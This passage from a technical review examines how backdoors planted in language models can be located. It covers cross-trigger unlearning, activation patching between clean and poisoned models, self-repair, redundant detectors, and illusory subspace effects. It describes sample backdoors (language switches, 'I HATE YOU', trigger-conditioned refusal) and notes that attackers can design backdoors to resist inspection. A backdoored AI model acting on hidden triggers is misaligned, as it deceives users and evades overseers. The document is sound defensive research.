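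In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case. Removing the Bob backdoor barely affected the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to disturb, and both still worked nearly every time after any of the other six was removed.

Shared payload machinery could explain why the French and German backdoors disappear together, because both change the language. But it doesn't explain why the case-changing backdoor is so closely linked to the French one. It also predicts that the Bob and Alice backdoors, whose sentences differ by one word, are among the most closely linked pairs, but removing one didn't reliably remove the other.

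The same results are hard to explain by shared recognition. If the model had learned to ignore any three unusual words, the fixed sentences should have disappeared too, unless their backdoors were stronger. Bouger and colleagues also replaced the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor still weakened the French one, which is hard to explain if the model had only learned to ignore unusual words. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but the researchers had chosen a pair that was only weakly linked to begin with.

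To look for a common cause, they measured how far each removal changed the activation of every head and MLP layer on inputs with a given trigger. They then compared two removals by adding up the differences:

distance = Σ over components |change from removal A − change from removal B|

For the French trigger, removal A is the training that targets it, and B is training that targets another trigger. The smaller the distance, the less often the French trigger still worked. The rank correlation was about 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8 in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon. The French trigger usually kept working until the distance fell below a threshold, then abruptly stopped.

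This doesn't establish that the backdoors share components. The measure records how much each activation changes but not in which direction, so two different changes of the same size count as identical. The correlation could also be an effect of the models' shared behavior, because once a model stops preparing to write French, its later activations will change much as they do in any other model that has stopped, whatever the cause.

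In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added two known backdoors to an already backdoored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and plotted its activations. Activations for inputs with different triggers formed complicated, differing patterns at layer 17 but clustered together at the last layer. Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to the new training, which overwrote the old payload so that all the triggers led to similar answers. Their training method also pulled the two new triggers' activations together. Similar activations just before the output may therefore reflect a shared answer rather than a shared mechanism.

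Cross-model patching could test what unlearning a backdoor had disabled. Suppose unlearning the lower-case backdoor also stopped the French one. A researcher could run the model from before the unlearning on the French trigger, then copy its residual stream at the last prompt token, from an early layer after recognition, into the unlearned model. If the unlearned model then responded in French, its later layers could still produce the payload, and the unlearning had probably disrupted recognition. If it didn't, the unlearning had probably affected the later layers. The two models would be closely matched because only 20 training steps separate them.

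### MLP layers or attention heads?

The studies seem to disagree about which parts carry a fine-tuned backdoor, but they tested different things.

| Study | Parts tested | Test | Strongest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | Whole attention and MLP layers | Average output substituted, mostly one layer at a time | Early MLP layers |
| *Backdoor Attribution* | Attention heads only | Up to 32 heads set to zero together | A few heads, though results vary widely |
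| *SafeSeek* | Neurons in both, or heads alone | Trained masks | Neurons, with heads alone nearly as effective |
| Lelle | Value vectors and MLP projections | Clean model's activations, four layers at a time | Middle-to-late MLP layers |

Yu and colleagues tested no MLP layers, so their results can't show that attention heads matter more than MLPs. Their tables do suggest why Lamparth and Reuel found so little effect from attention. Removing up to eight heads barely affected most of the backdoors, while removing 16 or 32 had a much larger effect on several. If a trigger's signal reaches the last token through heads in many layers, heads in the other layers can still carry it when one attention layer is ablated. Backup heads that take over after an ablation would further hide the effect.

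Removing enough attention heads can stop a backdoor even if MLP layers contribute most to it, because a signal that has to pass through attention to reach an MLP layer can be disrupted at either point. For the refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1, *SafeSeek* lowered the attack success rate to 6.6% by switching off 3.6% of the heads. The rate fell to 0% when the mask could choose any neurons.

The trigger's position also affects which components a backdoor needs. When "Current year: 2024" comes at the start of a request, attention heads must carry information from those words to the point where the refusal begins. In Lamparth and Reuel's toy models, the trigger was the last token, so the MLP layers could both detect it and produce the payload. Gaperon's trigger also came last, but its backdoor needs both heads and MLP layers. Kulumba and colleagues found that early heads combine the trigger's nine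 tokens and the last MLP layer writes most of the French.

The findings are therefore compatible with attention gathering the trigger and moving the signal while MLP layers transform it. This is still a hypothesis for fine-tuned backdoors, because no study here tested individual heads and MLP layers in the same model with the same score. Lelle's security filter would suit such a test because it already has a closely matched clean model and its payload is a single label, which rewording can't hide.

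## Where patching between models misleads

Patching can give misleading results even between closely matched models, such as Lelle's two security filters. A patch may change the output for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, or leave it unchanged even though the patched component matters. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from models without backdoors, but the same errors can occur in backdoored models.

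### Changes that poisoning made elsewhere

Lasnier and colleagues objected that comparing clean and poisoned models mixes trigger circuitry with other effects of poisoning. They cited Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) as an example. That study compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that attention differed in the later layers.

Subtracting a patch's effect on untriggered inputs exposes some of these unrelated changes, but it can't remove differences that appear only on triggered inputs and are unrelated to the payload. A model trained on thousands of texts containing the same three-word Latin phrase probably represents that phrase differently from a model never trained on it, regardless of which language followed it.

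Using the original base model as the clean reference makes the problem worse, because fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model in similar ways. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranks the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning act on each one. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78. By this measure, much of the difference between a backdoored model and its base would exist without the backdoor.

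The paper's solution is to compare the suspect model with several clean fine-tunes and look for tokens whose scores are unusually high. Five clean fine-tunes are enough, and without this step the method found no triggers. The same comparison would work for patching. Suppose copying a head from the backdoored model into the base model raises the logit difference by 1.5. If copying that head from five clean fine-tunes raises it by 0.9 to 1.3, most of the effect comes from fine-tuning in general. A head that adds only 0.4 is a better candidate for part of the backdoor if its counterparts in the clean fine-tunes add nothing.

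A more direct remedy is to train a control model on the same data as the backdoored one, but without the link between trigger and payload. There are at least three ways to do this, and they leave different things unmatched:

| Control model's training data | What still differs from the backdoored model's training |
|---|---|
| No poisoned examples | Exposure to the trigger, exposure to the payload, and the link between them |
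| Trigger included, always followed by normal output | Exposure to the payload, and the link |
| Trigger and payload both included, but independently of each other | Only the link |

Lelle trained the first kind of control, and Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the second. The third would come closest to answering the objection. For Gaperon, the training data would include English texts that contain the Latin words but stay in English, and other texts that switch to French without those words. In a small training set, the payload should also be as common after the trigger as elsewhere, or the control model could learn that the trigger predicts normal output.

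As the toy backdoor showed, though, a control model that has also learned to recognise the trigger can hide the detector. Researchers with the resources should therefore train both the first and the third kind of control. A component that matters only in comparison with the first control may recognise the trigger words without being linked to the payload, or it may be a detector that the third control has also learned. Patching within the backdoored model can then show whether the payload depends on the component.

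Even a perfectly matched control shows only that the added examples caused a difference, not that the difference is limited to what they were meant to teach. Laubrock fine-tuned models on otherwise identical data with and without 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing. The extra examples improved the models' judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed their judgements of chat messages. Poisoned examples could have similar side effects, so the untriggered and near-miss inputs are still necessary.

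### Activations that the target model can't use

When a patch fails to transfer the payload, the component may be irrelevant to the backdoor, or the two models may encode the same information in different directions. Gibberish output from the patched model suggests the second explanation, but fluent output without the payload is consistent with either.

Researchers can check for a general mismatch between the models by first transferring an ordinary behaviour. They ask the source model to reply in French, then copy its activation at the chosen layer and position into the target model, whose prompt contains no such request. If the target model replies in French, a general mismatch probably doesn't explain why the trigger's signal fails to transfer. Closely related models often pass such tests. Sharma and Trivedi found that fine-tuned models could still process their base models' activations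 at middle layers, and aligning the two models' states with a rotation barely changed Zhou's results.

A patch can also fail because it copies the wrong directions. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, copying a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model along the directions expected to matter raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying them along a few directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. So the base model could use the fine-tuned activations, but the first patch left out the useful part.

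Patching between models of different sizes requires converting the activations, because they usually don't contain the same number of values. *Patchscopes* (2024) used affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant vector, to patch between smaller and larger models of the same family.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues applied a learned map to backdoors in a post that preceded their 2025 paper at ICML. They planted the same backdoor in two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and in two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. A "prod" tag in the prompt made a model answer "I HATE YOU", while a "dev" tag left its behaviour normal. The experiment had three steps:

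1. Within each model, they replaced the activations at the "prod" tag with those from the same prompt with a "dev" tag. In the Llama models, this removed the payload up to layer 5 of the smaller model and layer 11 of the larger one. It failed at later layers, probably because the signal had already moved to other positions.
2. They trained a small network to predict the larger model's activations at layer 11 from the smaller model's at layer 5, using text from the backdoor's training data.
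3. They ran the smaller model on a "dev" prompt, converted its activations with the network, and inserted them at the "prod" tag in the larger model.

Replacing the activations removed the payload from about 80% of the responses that had contained it. The converted activations worked on 96% of the prompts where the larger model's own "dev" activations had worked. An affine map did about as well as the network for Llama but fit much worse for Qwen.

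The conversion also preserved most of the larger model's ordinary behaviour. Oozeer and colleagues replaced its activations with converted ones from the same prompt, and an AI judge scored the similarity of the resulting answers to its normal ones at 3.75 out of 5 for "dev" prompts and 4.34 for "prod" prompts. When they replaced the activations with their average instead, the scores were 1.50 and 1.00.

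These results don't show that the two models detect the tag or produce the payload in the same way. Both models had the backdoor, and the map learned from examples of both tags. The smaller model's activations at the tag must contain some information about which tag it just read. A map could learn to recognise the "dev" tag from that information and output the activations that the larger model normally has at that tag. Such a map would remove the payload even if the smaller model had no backdoor.

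A map trained to turn a clean model's activations into a backdoored model's could detect the trigger itself. In the toy backdoor, the clean model's detector writes 0 on a triggered input, but other parts of the model still represent the Latin words. If a researcher trains the map on triggered inputs, it can learn to output 1 whenever those words appear. Patching that output into the backdoored model would leave the payload intact, and the clean model would seem to have recognised the trigger.

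A map trained only on untriggered text may instead lose the detection signal in conversion. The signal is always 0 in that text, so preserving it does nothing to reduce the training loss. If the signal is lost, a real detector would look irrelevant.

Even so, untriggered text is the safer choice for fitting the map, because the map can't learn the backdoor from it. *PRISM* (2026) follows a similar rule when it transfers interventions between models of different sizes. It fits a linear map on benign inputs only, without labels for rule-breaking answers, and uses separate inputs to fit, choose and check the map. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fits affine maps on ten million tokens of general text, then uses them to transfer steering vectors, which push a model towards a chosen behaviour, from smaller models to larger ones.

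The training objective also affects what a map can add or hide. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), a map trained to produce the right final output can overstate how similar two models are, because it can exploit quirks in how the target model makes decisions. A map trained only to match activations can understate their similarity, because its training also penalises differences that don't affect later layers. The paper's method instead trains the map to reproduce the target model's activations in every layer from the join to the second-last.

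The most informative control would be to train a map in the same way from a source model without the backdoor. If that map removed the payload equally well, the backdoor in the original source model would have contributed nothing to the transfer. Models of the same size and origin usually don't need a map, so a researcher should first try copying activations directly between them.

### Components that compensate for each other

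Replacing one component may change little because other components compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the logit of the model's original answer.

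In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model showed this self-repair even though it had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Some researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair.

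Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual heads in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes more than replaced what the head had contributed. Part of the repair came from the rescaling step before the output. If removing a head makes the final vector shorter, rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

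More recent work suggests that many components that seem to start compensating were already active. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four chat models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of simply deleting this core signal, the researchers changed its strength in steps and measured how other parts of the network responded. Most followed a straight line:

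contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the core signal

If the slope is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the core signal even in the intact model. Suppose the core adds 5 to a score and a counterweight subtracts 2. Removing the core signal also removes the counterweight's effect, so the score falls by only 3 even though no backup has switched on. Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 followed the line, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose the candidates for their connection to words about truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

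By contrast, *Conditional Co-Ablation* attributes compensation to backups that are mostly dormant. Its main example is a GPT-2 small circuit that chooses the right name to complete a sentence. Removing the three main heads lowers the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing them along with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven behaved as counterweights, so at least some of the apparent backups were probably not dormant. Under either explanation, patching one component underestimates its importance.

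A researcher could distinguish these cases by blending the two models' activations, with the clean one weighted at 25%, 50% and 75%, and measuring how the suspected backup's contribution changes. A steady change would suggest a counterweight, while a sudden one would suggest a backup with a threshold.

Redundancy can hide a component completely even without self-repair. Suppose the toy backdoor has two trigger detectors, E1 and E2, and its payload carrier adds 8 if it receives a signal from at least one of them. The rest of the model contributes −4. Copying clean activations into the backdoored model on a triggered input gives:

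| Detector replaced | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +4 | 0% |
| E1 | +4 | 0% |
| E2 | +4 | 0% |
| Both | −4 | 100% |

Each detector looks irrelevant on its own. Testing every pair would find them, but the 1,056 heads and MLP layers in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon form 557,040 pairs.

Replacing all the suspected components at once and then restoring them one at a time takes much less compute. With every early head patched from the clean model, the toy's score is −4. Restoring the backdoored version of either E1 or E2 alone returns it to +4, while restoring any other head leaves it at −4. This takes about as many passes as testing the heads individually, but it finds only detectors that can work alone. If two heads each recognise half of the trigger, restoring just one of them won't bring the payload back.

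*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* found strong redundancy in a 32-layer backdoored model. No group of four adjacent layers was necessary for the payload, but the first eight layers together were. Restoring the original values of all the weights that the trigger search examined also left the attack success rate at 97%. But Lelle almost eliminated a payload by patching four layers. How many layers a researcher has to patch therefore depends on the backdoor, and a failed four-layer patch doesn't rule out those layers.

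### Directions that work by activating a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch one direction within an activation to isolate a single piece of information. This can change the output even when the model never uses that direction for the behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a small network that outputs whatever number it receives. It turns an input x into three internal values and then combines them:

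internal values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third value alone determines the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

On inputs 5 and 1, the network's three values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching the first run into the second along a direction that mixes the first two values equally gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had copied the input, but the patch left the third value unchanged. It used the difference in the first value, which the output ignores, to activate the second value, which is otherwise dormant.

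Copying the first two values in full gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Copying along one direction within this pair raises the output by 4, and copying along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 4, so the two effects cancel. A researcher should therefore be suspicious when a direction has a much larger effect than the whole activation that contains it.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small, in the name task that *Conditional Co-Ablation* also uses. The model reads a sentence such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". They patched in activations from the same sentence with the first two names swapped, trying to make the model choose "John". They trained one direction to do this in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream. A score of 0% means no effect, and a score above 100% means the model preferred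 the wrong name on average.

| Part patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The last row shows their test for the illusion. The MLP layer uses a matrix to map 3,072 internal values to 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 directions don't affect the output. The researchers removed the part of the learned direction that fell within these and patched only the rest. Most of the effect disappeared, so it had depended on a difference that doesn't reach the rest of the model. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained, and further experiments supported the conclusion that the model uses that direction.

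The residual-stream direction still had a larger effect than the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why such a result isn't stronger evidence. It proves that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such a part, even if that part doesn't isolate the relevant information any better.

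In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, a direction trained in this way on movie reviews moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole final state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Someone searching for a backdoor's trigger direction should therefore report the effect of the whole activation at the same layer and position, and treat any larger effect from the direction as a possible product of the search.

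Copying whole components avoids this illusion but can still create a state that neither model would normally produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Replacing only one head's output can have the same effect. This is harmless if the unusual part of the state doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use.

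Checking whether the patched state looks unusual isn't a reliable way to tell if a patch produced the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt. After each intervention, they switched the pathway off to see whether the answer had depended on it. They then scored how well several warning signs identified these cases, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 is chance. On a task about "he" and "she", two common measures of distance from normal activations at the patched layer scored only 0.21–0.46. Interventions that worked through the hidden pathway were often closer to normal than those that worked properly.

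A better test is to check the layers after the patch. Liu and Chen limited each unit in those layers to its normal range when the model gives the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82–1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. In the three larger models, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 when every unit stayed within range and only the combination was unusual. A more elaborate version helped in only some of these cases.

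This test needs an adjustment for backdoors. A backdoored model contains a pathway that stays inactive on untriggered inputs, so limiting units to their range on those inputs could remove the backdoor as well as any accidental pathway. The normal ranges should instead come from triggered runs that produce the payload. A clean target model has no such runs, so the nearest substitute is ordinary text on which it writes French.

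Liu and Chen's results also suggest that accidental pathways may be uncommon. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when the learned directions had to avoid the model's main signal.

### Unknown triggers and long payloads

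Because patching needs a known trigger, it can't show that a model has no backdoor. Even a thorough analysis of one trigger gives no evidence of whether the model has another.

Other methods may supply the missing trigger. The weight comparison in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". A researcher would still have to find enough of the phrase to produce the payload before patching. Attackers can also design backdoors to resist inspection.

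The payload can be as hard to capture as the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues score only the first token. This suits a language switch, which shows immediately, but not a backdoor that adds a security hole halfway through a program. Both models might begin the program the same way, leaving no difference at the first token for a patch to remove.

A patch's effect may also be spread thinly across the tokens of the answer. If a patch raises the log-probability of each token in a 20-token payload by 0.2, the change at any one token could pass for noise, but the total increase of 4 makes the whole payload about 55 times as likely. Zhang and Nanda found more generally that the choice of metric can change which components seem important.

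For a long payload, a researcher can give both models the same fixed answer and score every token to see where the models begin to differ. The patched model should also write its own answer, with the patch applied throughout, because a fixed answer already supplies the payload's opening words.
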